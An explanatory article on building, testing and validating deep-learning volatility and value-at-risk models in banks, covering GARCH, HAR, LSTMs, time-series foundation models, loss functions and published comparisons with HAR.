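# Deep-learning models of volatility and value-at-risk in banks: building, testing, validating and answering for them

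## Volatility, value-at-risk and model risk: the basic ideas

Banks that trade shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives estimate every day how much those positions could lose, relying mainly on two numbers. Volatility measures how widely a portfolio's value swings. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a loss that the portfolio should exceed only rarely, for instance on one day in a hundred. Banks have long calculated both with fairly simple statistics, but they can also use deep learning, which fits neural networks with many layers of adjustable weights to data. A bank that does so has to build and test the model, convince its own reviewers and perhaps its banking supervisor that it is sound, and decide who answers for the losses if the forecasts are wrong.

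These losses come from market risk, which the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology* defines as the risk of losses arising from movements in market prices. The Basel Committee is the international body where bank supervisors agree on common standards, which bind a bank once its country has written them into law.

### Returns and volatility

A return is the change in a price over a period, as a share of the price at the start. If an asset closes at Pₜ₋₁ on one day and at Pₜ on the next, its simple return is

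rₜ = Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁ − 1

Researchers who work with intraday prices generally prefer the log return, ln(Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁). For small moves, it nearly equals the percentage change in price. A rise of 1%, for example, is a log return of 0.995%. Log returns also add up, so the log returns of a session's five-minute intervals sum to the log return of the whole session.

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns over a stated period, here one day unless another is given. Its square is the variance. Nobody can observe the volatility of a particular day from closing prices, because the day supplies only one return, and a single draw reveals little about the spread it came from. An analyst can pool many days, at the price of mixing calm ones with turbulent ones, or can look inside the day. Realised variance takes the second route. As Cipollini, Cruciani and colleagues (2026), in *VOLatility Archive for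 Realized Estimates (VOLARE)*, define it, realised variance is the sum of the squared log returns over the m short intervals of a trading day:

RV = r₁² + r₂² + … + rₘ²

Realised volatility is the square root of that sum. The VOLARE archive samples prices every minute or every five minutes. Shorter intervals give more observations but also more noise from the mechanics of trading. The archive's regular price series for US shares run from 9:30 to 16:05, so a day's realised variance leaves out overnight price changes. This matters to a bank that holds its positions until the next close, because it bears overnight losses too.

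### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Write L for tomorrow's loss, with a gain counting as a negative loss, and c for a confidence level such as 99%. The definitions in He and Rachev (2026), in *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?*, are the usual ones:

VaR(c) = the smallest x for which Pr(L ≤ x) ≥ c

ES(c) = 1/(1 − c) × the integral of VaR(u) for u from c to 1

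VaR is a quantile of the loss distribution, so it does not measure how large losses are beyond that point. A trader who sells insurance against a market crash can have a modest 99% VaR and still face ruin on the worst 1% of days. Expected shortfall (ES) accounts for the size of these losses by averaging over the whole tail. For a continuous distribution, it is the mean loss on days when the loss exceeds VaR.

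The worked figures from here on use one invented portfolio, the example book, worth $100 million with a daily volatility of 1%. One standard deviation is therefore $1 million. If returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, both measures are fixed multiples of the volatility σ:

VaR(c) = σ × z

ES(c) = σ × φ(z) / (1 − c)

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability c, and φ is the standard normal density. At 99%, z is 2.326, so the one-day VaR of the example book is about $2.33 million. At 97.5%, z is 1.960 and φ(z) is 0.0584. Dividing φ(z) by 0.025 gives 2.338, so the ES is about $2.34 million.

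The two figures nearly match only because we assumed a normal distribution. Market returns have fatter tails, meaning more extreme days than a normal distribution implies, and modellers often use a Student-t distribution to capture them. The table applies He and Rachev's formulas for both distributions to the example book, with volatility held at 1%.

| One-day measure | Normal | Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom |
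|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | $1.64 million | $1.56 million |
| 99% VaR | $2.33 million | $2.61 million |
| 97.5% ES | $2.34 million | $2.73 million |

A good VaR forecast requires a suitable return distribution as well as a good volatility forecast. If returns follow the distribution in the Student-t column, a modeller who forecasts volatility perfectly but assumes normality will put the 99% VaR about a tenth too low and the ES about a seventh too low. The same mistake makes the 95% VaR slightly too high.

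### What banks do with the numbers

The most immediate use of VaR is in setting trading limits. Suppose the bank caps the one-day 99% VaR of the example book at $2.5 million. At $2.33 million, the traders can take on a little more risk, but a 10% rise in volatility would put the book over the limit and they would have to sell or hedge. Such limits do constrain traders in practice, though management can change them. Risk.net reported in *Goldman breached VAR limit 16 times in H1* that Goldman Sachs exceeded its trading risk limits 16 times in the first half of one year and temporarily raised its firm-wide VaR limit in the second quarter.

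The second use of VaR is in setting capital requirements. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money and similar resources that can absorb losses, and a bank with permission to use an internal model calculates part of that requirement itself. JPMorgan Chase's *Pillar 3 Regulatory Capital Disclosures* (2026) give figures for the quarter to June. The bank manages its risk using a one-day VaR at a confidence level of roughly 95%, but calculates capital using a ten-business-day VaR at 99%, on a somewhat different set of positions. The ten-day VaR averaged $209 million, and multiplying it by 3.0, the regulatory minimum, gave a requirement of $628 million. A second requirement, from a VaR calibrated to a year of severe market stress, came to $1,377 million. Together they made up a little under a quarter of the bank's $8.9 billion of market-risk capital, most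 of which came from charges that do not depend on its internal models.

Most EU banks scale one-day VaR to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten, which gives $7.36 million for the example book. A multiplier of 3 raises that to $22.1 million. Supervisors increase the multiplier when losses have exceeded VaR too often or when they find other faults in the model. The European Banking Authority's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers all 43 EU banks with internal market-risk models, and 31 of them had a multiplier above 3. The average was 3.56 and the highest 5.63. With the same VaR, the example book would need $26.2 million of capital at the average multiplier and $41.4 million at the highest, before any stressed measure.

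Newer Basel standards replace VaR with ES for this purpose. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes their text, which requires banks to compute ES daily at the 97.5% level. JPMorgan Chase's capital in June 2026 was still based on VaR, as was the EBA's exercise, so risk departments have to work with both.

Under the disclosure standard in the Basel Committee's *Market risk*, a bank with an internal model also publishes its ES figures each quarter, along with the number of exceptions (days on which the loss exceeded the VaR forecast) and an analysis of the important outliers. Once a year, the bank describes the model in general terms and explains how it validates the model. Investors can therefore see some of the model's record, but very little about how it works.

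### The three standard models

Historical simulation assumes that tomorrow will resemble some day in the recent past. The bank applies each daily market move from a window of, say, 250 days to today's positions and sorts the resulting losses. The 99% VaR is then the third-largest loss. The 97.5% ES is the sum of the six largest losses and a quarter of the seventh, divided by 6.25. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and anyone can look up which days produced the result. Its weakness is that every day in the window has the same weight until it drops out, so VaR rises slowly when markets become more volatile and can fall abruptly a year after a crash, even if nothing happens that day. The EBA found that 67% of the banks use historical simulation, 57% look back only the minimum one year, and 77% leave the data unweighted. Even so, banks' figures for the same portfolio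 differ. On the EBA's hypothetical portfolios, the average spread in VaR was 14%, measured as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum. At that spread, the upper quartile is about a third higher than the lower.

GARCH(1,1) lets volatility change from day to day. Robert Engle introduced the parent model, ARCH, in 1982, and Tim Bollerslev generalised it in 1986. The variance equation is

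σₜ² = ω + a·rₜ₋₁² + b·σₜ₋₁²

Today's variance is a constant (ω), plus a share (a) of yesterday's squared return, plus a share (b) of yesterday's variance. As an illustration, take ω = 0.02, a = 0.08 and b = 0.90, with returns in per cent, which gives a long-run volatility of 1%. After a loss of 3% on a day when volatility stood at 1%, the new variance is 0.02 + 0.08 × 9 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.64, and the new volatility is 1.28%. The 99% VaR on a $100 million book rises overnight from $2.33 million to $2.98 million, and a desk with the $2.5 million limit would have to shrink the book to about $84 million. The VaR from historical simulation would barely change, because the new loss would enter at the top of the list and push each of the others down one place.

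HAR, the heterogeneous autoregressive model, forecasts realised variance from its own recent past. Fulvio Corsi proposed it in 2009. In the version that Cipollini and colleagues use, it reads

RVₜ = ω + β₁·RV(day) + β₂·RV(week) + β₃·RV(month) + εₜ

The daily term is yesterday's realised variance, the weekly term is its average from two to five days ago, and the monthly term is its average from six to 22 days ago. The error term is εₜ. Ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a straight line, is enough to estimate the four coefficients. HAR uses intraday prices, which give a much less noisy measure of variance than the single squared daily return in GARCH. It produces only a variance, so to calculate VaR, a bank must add a return distribution and allow for the overnight price move.

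### Model risk

On 17 April 2026 the three US federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or OCC, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new text appeared simultaneously in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies define model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models", and add that these consequences may result from decisions based on a model's output. A bad VaR forecast, for example, does harm only if someone acts on it.

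A model can be wrong. Suppose the volatility of the example book has doubled to 2% and the model still estimates it at 1%. The bank then reports a VaR of $2.33 million when the right figure is $4.65 million, and the error carries into every limit and capital calculation that uses the reported VaR.

People can also misuse a correct model. Suppose volatility really is 1%, but a manager uses the one-day VaR to estimate what the bank might lose while selling the whole book, which would take two weeks. The comparable figure over ten trading days is $7.36 million. A validator could re-run the one-day forecast for months and find no fault in it. The agencies say that even a fundamentally sound model with accurate outputs can carry high model risk if people misapply it.

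Either failure matters more when more depends on the model's output. The agencies distinguish a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk grows with the model's complexity, the number of its assumptions and the weakness of its data. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and the size of the business it affects. The agencies generally consider models riskier if banks use them to manage financial risks or meet regulatory requirements, and banks usually use VaR models for both.

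### The people involved

Developers, usually quantitative analysts, choose the data, the method and the assumptions, and run the first tests. The agencies stress how much judgement this takes. Traders and their managers use the output. They know the positions and may be the first to notice an implausible figure, but they have a reason to prefer a low VaR, since it leaves them more room under the limit.

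Validators assess whether the model is sound and fit for its use. Their review should provide what the agencies call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed. At JPMorgan Chase a separate unit, Model Risk Governance and Review, approves new models and material changes to old ones. Internal audit examines whether the bank's arrangements for managing model risk are rigorous and whether staff follow them, generally without repeating the validators' tests.

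The chief risk officer, the executive in charge of the risk function, sits above these groups and typically oversees the limits and hears disputes that developers and validators cannot settle. The board of directors approves how much risk the bank is willing to take and holds the executives to it. The supervisor, who is outside the bank, decides whether the bank may use an internal model to calculate its capital requirement, and can increase that requirement by raising the multiplier if the model is weak.

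### Why deep learning attracts modellers and worries approvers

The GARCH equation above raises the variance forecast equally for a 3% gain and a 3% loss, although volatility often responds more strongly to losses, as Cipollini and colleagues note. A modeller has to write that asymmetry, and every other pattern the model is to capture, into the equation. A neural network can find such patterns in the data, including combinations of inputs that nobody thought to specify. *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* (2025) describes this ability to capture nonlinear relationships as deep learning's great strength. But more flexibility does not guarantee better forecasts. He and Rachev used boosted trees, a simpler kind of machine learning, to decide how to blend two estimates of the correlations between assets, and over 3,772 trading days the evidence that this beat an equal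 blend was inconclusive. Flexibility also makes a network harder to validate. A validator can see from b = 0.90 in a GARCH model that nine-tenths of yesterday's variance carries over into today's, and argue about whether that is sensible, but the thousands of weights in a network have no such individual meaning. If the network's VaR for the example book drops from $2.33 million to $1.80 million overnight, the developers may be unable to explain why, and the chief risk officer has to decide whether to let the traders take more risk.

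## Building a deep-learning forecast of volatility or value-at-risk

A developer has to decide what to forecast before choosing a network. That decision largely determines the loss function, the formula that scores each forecast against the outcome and that the network is trained to minimise. It also determines how much calculation is needed to turn the network's output into a VaR figure.

### The target

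One option is to forecast tomorrow's variance and convert it into VaR. An advantage is that intraday prices provide a usable measurement of variance every day, whereas losses exceed the 99% VaR on only one day in a hundred. But if the model assumes that each return equals a mean plus the day's volatility times a random shock whose distribution never changes, VaR and ES both follow from the volatility through fixed multipliers, as *Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* sets out. The estimated VaR of the example book would then stay the same even if the market shifted from frequent moderate losses to rare huge ones while volatility remained at 1%.

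A network can instead forecast the 1% quantile of the return, which is the 99% VaR with its sign reversed. *Estimating value at risk* (Ormaniec, Pitera and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach because it requires no assumption about the distribution. The forecast can respond to a change in the shape of the tail, but the network has to learn that response from very few extreme days.

The most ambitious target is the whole distribution of tomorrow's return, which yields VaR and ES at every confidence level. A developer can choose the target independently of the architecture. *DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) keeps the body of a network the same and attaches different output layers to it. A Gaussian layer produces a mean and a variance, a Student-t layer allows for fat tails, a mixture layer blends several distributions, and a quantile layer produces a list of quantiles. For layers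 that output a density, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the density at the actual return. Because nearly all returns lie in the middle of the distribution, a network can score well on this loss and still estimate the 1% tail poorly.

### Inputs and architectures

The inputs can be just a window of past returns, but a small network makes better use of them if the developer transforms them first. Volatility depends more on the size of returns than on their sign, and a network given only raw returns has to learn to square them. Ormaniec and colleagues subtract the window's mean from each return and add polynomials of the result up to the fourth power. Without this step, their network had difficulty estimating even the variance. *Regime-Gated Residual Mixture-of-Experts for Cross-Sectional Volatility Forecasting* (Ye and Borde, 2026) uses sixteen inputs per stock: volatility over the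 last 5, 20 and 60 days, cumulative returns over 5 and 20 days, a momentum indicator and the ten latest daily returns.

Ye and Borde's networks are multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a nonlinear function, so stacked layers can represent nonlinear relationships. The network has no built-in representation of time, so the developer has to summarise the past in its inputs.

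Other architectures take the series itself as input. A convolutional network slides a short filter along it, so the same local pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. A recurrent network processes the days in order and carries a memory forward. A transformer processes all the days at once and uses a mechanism called attention to compute, for each position in the series, how much weight to give every other position. It can therefore link today to a similar episode two years ago without passing the information through every day in between. A transformer generally needs much more training data than a small recurrent network, however.

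Hybrids start from a standard model. The simplest feeds a GARCH volatility forecast to the network as an additional input, so the network has to learn only what GARCH misses. But the bank then has two models to maintain, and any fault in the GARCH estimate passes into the network. The extra input also does not always help. Ormaniec and colleagues tried giving their network the output of a simpler VaR estimator, and found that the polynomials alone gave the most stable model. Other hybrids place a recurrent network inside an econometric equation. *A Bayesian Long Short-Term Memory Model for Value at Risk* (2020) describes an earlier model of this kind, built on a stochastic-volatility equation, and criticizes it for still depending on an assumed return distribution.

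Generative models can simulate market scenarios. In a generative adversarial network, one network turns random numbers into artificial returns while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and the first is trained to defeat the second. A variational autoencoder compresses real data into a few random variables and learns to reconstruct the data from them. Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen (2024), in *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting*, note that such models are appealing for data that standard econometric tools approximate poorly. A bank could revalue its positions in 10,000 simulated scenarios and take the loss exceeded in 100 of them as its 99% value-at-risk. This suits a portfolio of options, whose losses are not proportional to market moves. But the generator is trained on the same short history as any other model, so simulating more scenarios adds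 no evidence about crashes.

### From a window of returns to a forecast: the LSTM

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is the recurrent network that researchers have most often applied to VaR. Its memory is a set of numbers, the cell state c. On each day t, the network takes the day's inputs xₜ and its own output from the previous day, hₜ₋₁, and computes

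fₜ = sigmoid(weighted sum of xₜ and hₜ₋₁), the forget gate

iₜ = sigmoid(another weighted sum), the input gate

oₜ = sigmoid(another weighted sum), the output gate

gₜ = tanh(another weighted sum), the candidate memory

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh to a value between −1 and 1. Each weighted sum has its own weights, which stay the same from day to day.

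An LSTM memory cell that tracks turbulence might have a state of 0.50 when the market falls by 4%. With illustrative values of 0.9 for the forget gate, 0.6 for the input gate and 0.8 for the candidate, the new state is 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.93. If the next day is quiet, with the forget gate still at 0.9, an input gate of 0.1 and a candidate of −0.2, the state falls to 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.82. GARCH also carries over a share of yesterday's variance, but that share is the same every day. The LSTM recalculates its gates from the latest data, so it can drop a shock quickly in some situations and retain it in others.

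In the 1% version of Ormaniec and colleagues' model, the window is 250 days long. The output h after the last day enters an ordinary layer of 16 neurons, and a final layer reduces the result to one number, the VaR forecast. Training begins with random weights. The software produces forecasts for many windows, computes the average loss, works out how a small change in each weight would alter that loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this until the loss on separate validation data stops falling.

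A single recurrent layer of five neurons was enough, and adding a second layer did not improve the results on test data. The network has about 330 adjustable weights, based on a count of its matrices and excluding a normalisation layer. That is very few for deep learning but many more than the three parameters of GARCH(1,1).

### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model is a neural network already trained on many unrelated series, such as weather, electricity use, retail sales and road traffic. The user can apply it to a new series with or without further training. Using it without further training is called zero-shot forecasting. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) describes nine of these foundation models, which range from under one million to 205 million weights.

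The nine models forecast in three stages. In tokenisation, the model turns the history, typically 1,000 daily volatilities in Brini's set-up, into units it can process. Most models cut the series into short stretches called patches and convert each into a list of numbers. In encoding, a transformer relates the patches to one another, without HAR's fixed daily, weekly and monthly terms. The smallest model, Tiny Time Mixers, uses multilayer perceptrons instead of a transformer. In decoding, a final layer turns the result into quantiles, the parameters of a distribution, simulated paths or a single figure.

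Because a pretrained model has already been trained by someone else, a bank can apply it on day one to a new product with a short history. For VaR, though, the available outputs often don't extend far enough into the tail. Google's TimesFM, which has 200 million weights, supplies only deciles, so its lowest quantile is 10%. Goel and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it (continued its training) on stock returns to produce the 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% quantiles. They left the transformer layers unchanged and adjusted other parts of the network. They concluded that fine-tuning is practically necessary for VaR, and *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for volatility. But fine-tuning for VaR again requires examples of extreme days, and pretraining was supposed to relieve the shortage of them. Goel and colleagues' training period, from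 2005 to 2011, has only about 18 days per stock beyond the 1% quantile.

### Loss functions for variance and VaR

For a variance forecast F and realised variance RV, the QLIKE loss is

L = RV/F − ln(RV/F) − 1

QLIKE is zero when the forecast is exactly right. If realised variance is 1, the loss is 0.31 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.07 for a forecast of 1.5, so QLIKE penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates of the same size, as a risk manager would. It depends only on the ratio of forecast to realised variance, whereas squared error gives most of the weight to a few turbulent days.

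Realised variance is a noisy measurement, and the noise can make a worse forecast look better. *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies* (Patton, 2011) derives the conditions under which a loss function still ranks forecasts correctly, as long as the measurement is right on average, and QLIKE is one loss function that meets them.

The forecast that minimises expected QLIKE is the mean of the variance, and squaring a forecast of mean volatility gives a number that is too low. For example, if volatility is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, its mean is 1%, which gives a variance of 1 squared percentage point when squared. The mean variance is (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25. Brini found that realised variance exceeded the squared volatility forecasts by 3% to 72% on average, depending on the model and horizon.

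For VaR, the standard choice is the pinball loss, also called the quantile score. With r for the return, q for the forecast quantile and α for its level, it is

L = (1 − α) × (q − r) if r is below q

L = α × (r − q) otherwise

At the 1% level with a forecast of −2.33%, a return of −4% gives a pinball loss of 0.99 × 1.67, or about 1.65. A return of +0.5% gives a loss of 0.01 × 2.83, or about 0.03. These unequal weights make the quantile the best forecast. Lowering q slightly reduces the loss by 0.99 of the change on each day with an exception and raises it by 0.01 of the change on every other day. These effects balance when exceptions make up exactly 1% of days. Ormaniec and colleagues tried adding penalties for forecasts far from the actual return, but the plain pinball loss worked best.

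### Why expected shortfall has no loss function of its own

A risk measure is elicitable if some loss function has its lowest expected value when the forecast equals the true value of the measure. The mean is elicitable through squared error, and VaR through the pinball loss. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) proves that ES is not elicitable.

The proof uses the fact that if an elicitable measure has the same value for two distributions, it must keep that value when they are mixed. Forecasting that value minimises the expected loss under each distribution. If a coin toss decides every day which distribution applies, the overall expected loss is the average of the two expected losses, so the same forecast still minimises it.

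ES fails this test. Suppose distribution A produces a loss of $2 million on 5% of days and no loss otherwise. Distribution B produces a loss of $3 million on 1.25% of days, $1 million on another 5%, and none otherwise. Losses on the worst 2.5% of days average $2 million in both cases. In an equal mixture of the two, $3 million losses occur on 0.625% of days and $2 million losses fill the rest of the worst 2.5%, so the ES is $2.25 million. Any loss function that made $2 million the best forecast under both A and B would also, wrongly, make it the best forecast for the mixture.

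*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) still gave ES's lack of elicitability as a reason why it could not be backtested by comparing scores. The solution was to forecast VaR and ES together. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) had already observed that once VaR is fixed, ES is the average of the losses beyond it, and averages are elicitable. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, then proved that VaR and ES are jointly elicitable under mild conditions. They found a family of suitable loss functions, each with a term that combines the two forecasts. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, point out that this term cannot be split into separate parts for VaR and ES.

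Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, chose a particularly convenient member of the family. Let v be the forecast quantile and e the forecast average return beyond it, both negative, with e below v. For a return r, the loss is

L = (v − r)/(α × |e|) + v/e + ln(|e|) − 1 if r is at or below v

L = v/e + ln(|e|) − 1 otherwise

At α = 2.5%, the normal values for the example book are v = −1.96 and e = −2.34, in per cent. A return of −4% then gives a loss of 35.6, and any return above −1.96% gives a loss of 0.69. This is the only function in the family for which the difference in loss between two forecasts stays the same whether the bank measures returns in per cent or in dollars. However, the size of the return enters the formula only on exception days, so a single crash can change a network's weights a lot.

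*Deep neural expected shortfall regression with tail-robustness* offers an alternative with two networks. The first fits the quantile by pinball loss. The second fits ES to an adjusted version of the data, in which returns above the forecast quantile no longer differ in size. Small errors in the first network have little effect on the second. To limit the influence of a crash, the second network uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. However, the Huber loss biases the ES estimate when losses are skewed, and a developer has to tune the threshold between small and large errors. The method's real-data test used rainfall, so it doesn't show how the method behaves on market returns.

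### From a volatility forecast to VaR

A developer who chose variance as the target still has to estimate the tail of the return distribution to calculate VaR. Filtered historical simulation does this with past returns, each divided by the volatility forecast for its day. The developer multiplies these standardised returns by tomorrow's volatility forecast and reads off the quantile. A 4% loss on a day with forecast volatility of 2% becomes a standardised return of −2, which counts as a 2% loss when tomorrow's forecast is 1%. Suppose the eleventh-worst of 1,000 standardised returns is −2.6, so 1% are worse. With forecast volatility at 1%, the 99% VaR of the example book is $2.6 million. If the forecast rises to 1.28% the next day, VaR rises to $3.33 million, whereas VaR from plain historical simulation would hardly change.

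The method also corrects forecasts that are always too high or too low by the same proportion. If the network always forecasts volatility 10% too low, the standardised returns are too large by the same factor, and multiplying them by the forecast gives the right result. The method also largely corrects for the omission of overnight moves from realised variance, as long as they add a steady share to the daily variance. It does not correct an error that appears only in turbulent markets.

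Extreme-value theory smooths the far tail instead of relying on individual days. Beyond a high threshold u, losses from many distributions approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with a scale β and a shape ξ that is larger for fatter tails. If a share p of standardised losses exceeds u, then

VaR(c) = u + (β/ξ) × [((1 − c)/p)^(−ξ) − 1]

ES(c) = (VaR(c) + β − ξu)/(1 − ξ)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 standardised losses exceed 1.6, and the fit gives β = 0.5 and ξ = 0.2. With volatility at 1%, the 99% VaR of the example book is $2.55 million and its 97.5% ES is $2.69 million. The estimate now uses fifty observations instead of ten, but ξ still has a standard error of about 0.17. Raising ξ to 0.4 increases the VaR by 7% and the ES by 15%.

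Developers can also fit a ready-made distribution to the standardised returns. Ye and Borde use a Student-t, which they estimate from the same window of data as the network.

### Why the data are scarce

Only about ten returns in 1,000 trading days (about four years) fall beyond the 1% quantile, or two or three a year. Goel and colleagues estimate that 20 years of daily data contain about 5,000 observations. About 50 of these would lie beyond the quantile, while deep-learning models often have millions of weights. Extreme days also cluster, so those 50 may come from a few crises.

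Suppose the example book's returns are normal and its volatility never changes. A 99% VaR read directly from 1,000 sorted returns has a standard error of about $0.12 million. Estimating volatility from the same returns and multiplying by 2.326 reduces the standard error to $0.05 million, because every return then contributes to the estimate. This gain is much of the reason for choosing volatility as the model's target, but it holds only if the multiplier is right.

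Pooling many assets gives a network more training data. Ye and Borde train a single network on 1,027 US stocks, so two years of data contain about half a million stock-days. But most stocks fall together in a crash, so the number of separate extreme events grows far less than the number of rows.

### Training without looking ahead

A fair test uses only data from after the training and validation period. Ye and Borde train and validate on 504 trading days, test on the next 63 and then move both windows forward by 63 days. This gives 30 test quarters from April 2018 to October 2025. A short window keeps outdated patterns out of the training data, but it may contain no crisis. Ormaniec and colleagues instead split 30 years of data once, using the first 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 10% for testing. That leaves about 500 test days, on which a correct 1% VaR should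 produce about five exceptions.

Training the same network twice on the same data can give different forecasts, because each run starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. A developer who trains only once may get a good seed and not learn that the design fails with others. Ye and Borde trained every design with 30 seeds and counted a run as collapsed if its average QLIKE on the test data exceeded 2. The larger multilayer perceptron collapsed in 3 runs. When they added two measures of recent volatility to its inputs, it collapsed in all 30, although its ability to rank stocks by volatility barely changed. A mixture of experts, which blends the forecasts of several small networks, collapsed in 24 runs, and its average QLIKE was 8,775. In practice, an average that high occurs only when some variance forecasts are close to zero, and the VaR calculated from them would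 also be close to zero.

Averaging several networks reduces the effect of luck. If the errors of any two networks have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten has 55% of the error variance of one, and adding more networks cannot bring it below 50%. Different kinds of model may have less correlated errors, which is why Brini's average of a foundation model and a logarithmic HAR works well. A collapsed run can still distort the mean. If nine networks forecast volatility of 1% and the tenth forecasts nearly zero, the mean is 0.9% and VaR is 10% too low, while the median remains 1%.

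Leakage occurs when training or model selection uses information the bank could not have had on the forecast date. Shuffling days between the training and test sets causes it, and so does scaling the inputs by an average that includes later years. Ye and Borde estimate the scaling from training data alone, but include only stocks that were still listed at the end of the sample, which leaves out companies that failed before then. Targets that span several days can also cause leakage. On Monday, a developer does not yet know the volatility of the next five days, so Monday cannot enter the training data until those days have passed. Brini applies this rule to the regressions that forecast several days ahead directly.

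With a foundation model, leakage may have happened before the bank received it. Brini tested models released in 2024 and 2025, and most of their makers do not publish when the training data end. Brini thinks memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because the smallest model did best and the known training collections contain no realised variances. However, other series in those collections could still reflect past market turmoil. Only days after the makers last changed the weights are certain to be new to the model, and a year of those days contains just two or three exceptions at the 1% level.

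## Comparing deep learning with the standard models

Most published comparisons score volatility forecasts. Far fewer score VaR forecasts, although VaR is the number a bank uses. Even for volatility, the result can depend as much on how well the researchers fitted HAR as on the network they compared with it.

### Networks against HAR

Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2023) make the best-known case for neural networks in *A Machine Learning Approach to Volatility Forecasting*. They forecast next-day realised variance for 29 shares in the Dow Jones index. They gave the networks the same three inputs as HAR, trained them once on 2,964 days and tested them on the last 847. All eight versions had a squared error between 1% and 5% lower than HAR's. They then added nine predictors, including the volatility implied by option prices and the dates of earnings announcements. The best network's error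 was then 11.5% below that of the original HAR. But the error of a HAR model fitted to logarithms (Log-HAR) was 9.9% below it with the same predictors, so most of the improvement came from the extra data.

Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, reached the opposite conclusion with 1,445 US stocks, tested from January 2022 to late 2023. They re-estimated HAR every day on the latest 630 days. The best version had an average QLIKE of 0.314, against 0.350 for two methods that combine many decision trees and 0.477 for a feedforward network. They argue that earlier researchers had handicapped HAR, in one case by re-estimating it only every 250 days. But their own test handicaps the machine-learning models, which they trained on data up to 2020, tuned on 2021 and then left unchanged for nearly two years. By their timings, tuning and refitting the network every day would have taken about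 three hours per stock, which is impractical for 1,445 stocks but feasible for a bank with a few important series.

Studies differ on how much refitting matters. Audrino and Chassot found that HAR deteriorated substantially even when refitted every two or five days. Brini found a much smaller effect: refitting Log-HAR every 22 days instead of daily raised its loss by at most 2.5%. The choice of scale mattered far more. One day ahead, a HAR model estimated by ordinary regression on variance had a QLIKE 18.7% higher than Log-HAR's. So a network could beat that HAR model by 10% and still do clearly worse than Log-HAR.

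In *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Kılıç (2025) refitted both kinds of model once a year, starting with S&P 500 data for 1996–2005 and testing on each following year up to 2023. The machine-learning models were boosted trees, feedforward networks and four kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs. With past volatility as the only input, none did consistently better than the econometric models. Two extensions of HAR performed best; their coefficients change between calm and turbulent markets, abruptly in one and gradually in the other. Adding financial and economic predictors narrowed the gap, but the networks still did not outperform the econometric models.

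These extensions capture a nonlinear pattern that might otherwise seem to require a network, and a validator can still read their coefficients. However, the test covers only one index. Kılıç also used the validation data to choose each network's depth every year, and the LSTM's depth swung repeatedly between one layer and five, so the data apparently contained little evidence for any particular depth.

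### Foundation models on realised volatility

Brini's 2026 comparison is the broadest test of time-series foundation models on volatility. It covers 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts, with forecasts one, five and 22 trading days ahead. Brini used nine foundation models without further training, and trained three conventional machine-learning models on each asset's latest 1,000 days. The table shows selected results, each given as the model's QLIKE divided by Log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets. A figure below 1 means the model did better than Log-HAR.

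| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers (foundation) | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (foundation) | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial (foundation) | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Lag-Llama (foundation) | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |
| HAR, fitted to volatility | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| LSTM | 1.047 | 1.224 | 1.196 |
| Feedforward network | 1.142 | 1.215 | 1.203 |
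| Boosted trees | 1.171 | 1.367 | 1.274 |

Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest foundation model, beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, and its lead never exceeded 1.6%. Six of the nine models did not beat Log-HAR at any horizon. A bank that picked a foundation model by reputation or size could easily have got a worse forecast than Log-HAR, a regression with four coefficients, would have given it.

Even Tiny Time Mixers' small lead came mostly from a smaller bias. All the models tended to forecast too low a variance, but Tiny Time Mixers did so less than most. When Brini rescaled each model's forecasts by its own recent ratio of realised to forecast variance, the lead over Log-HAR disappeared at one and five days. Filtered historical simulation already corrects a constant bias of this kind, so a bank that uses it to calculate VaR should expect little or no benefit from the lead at short horizons.

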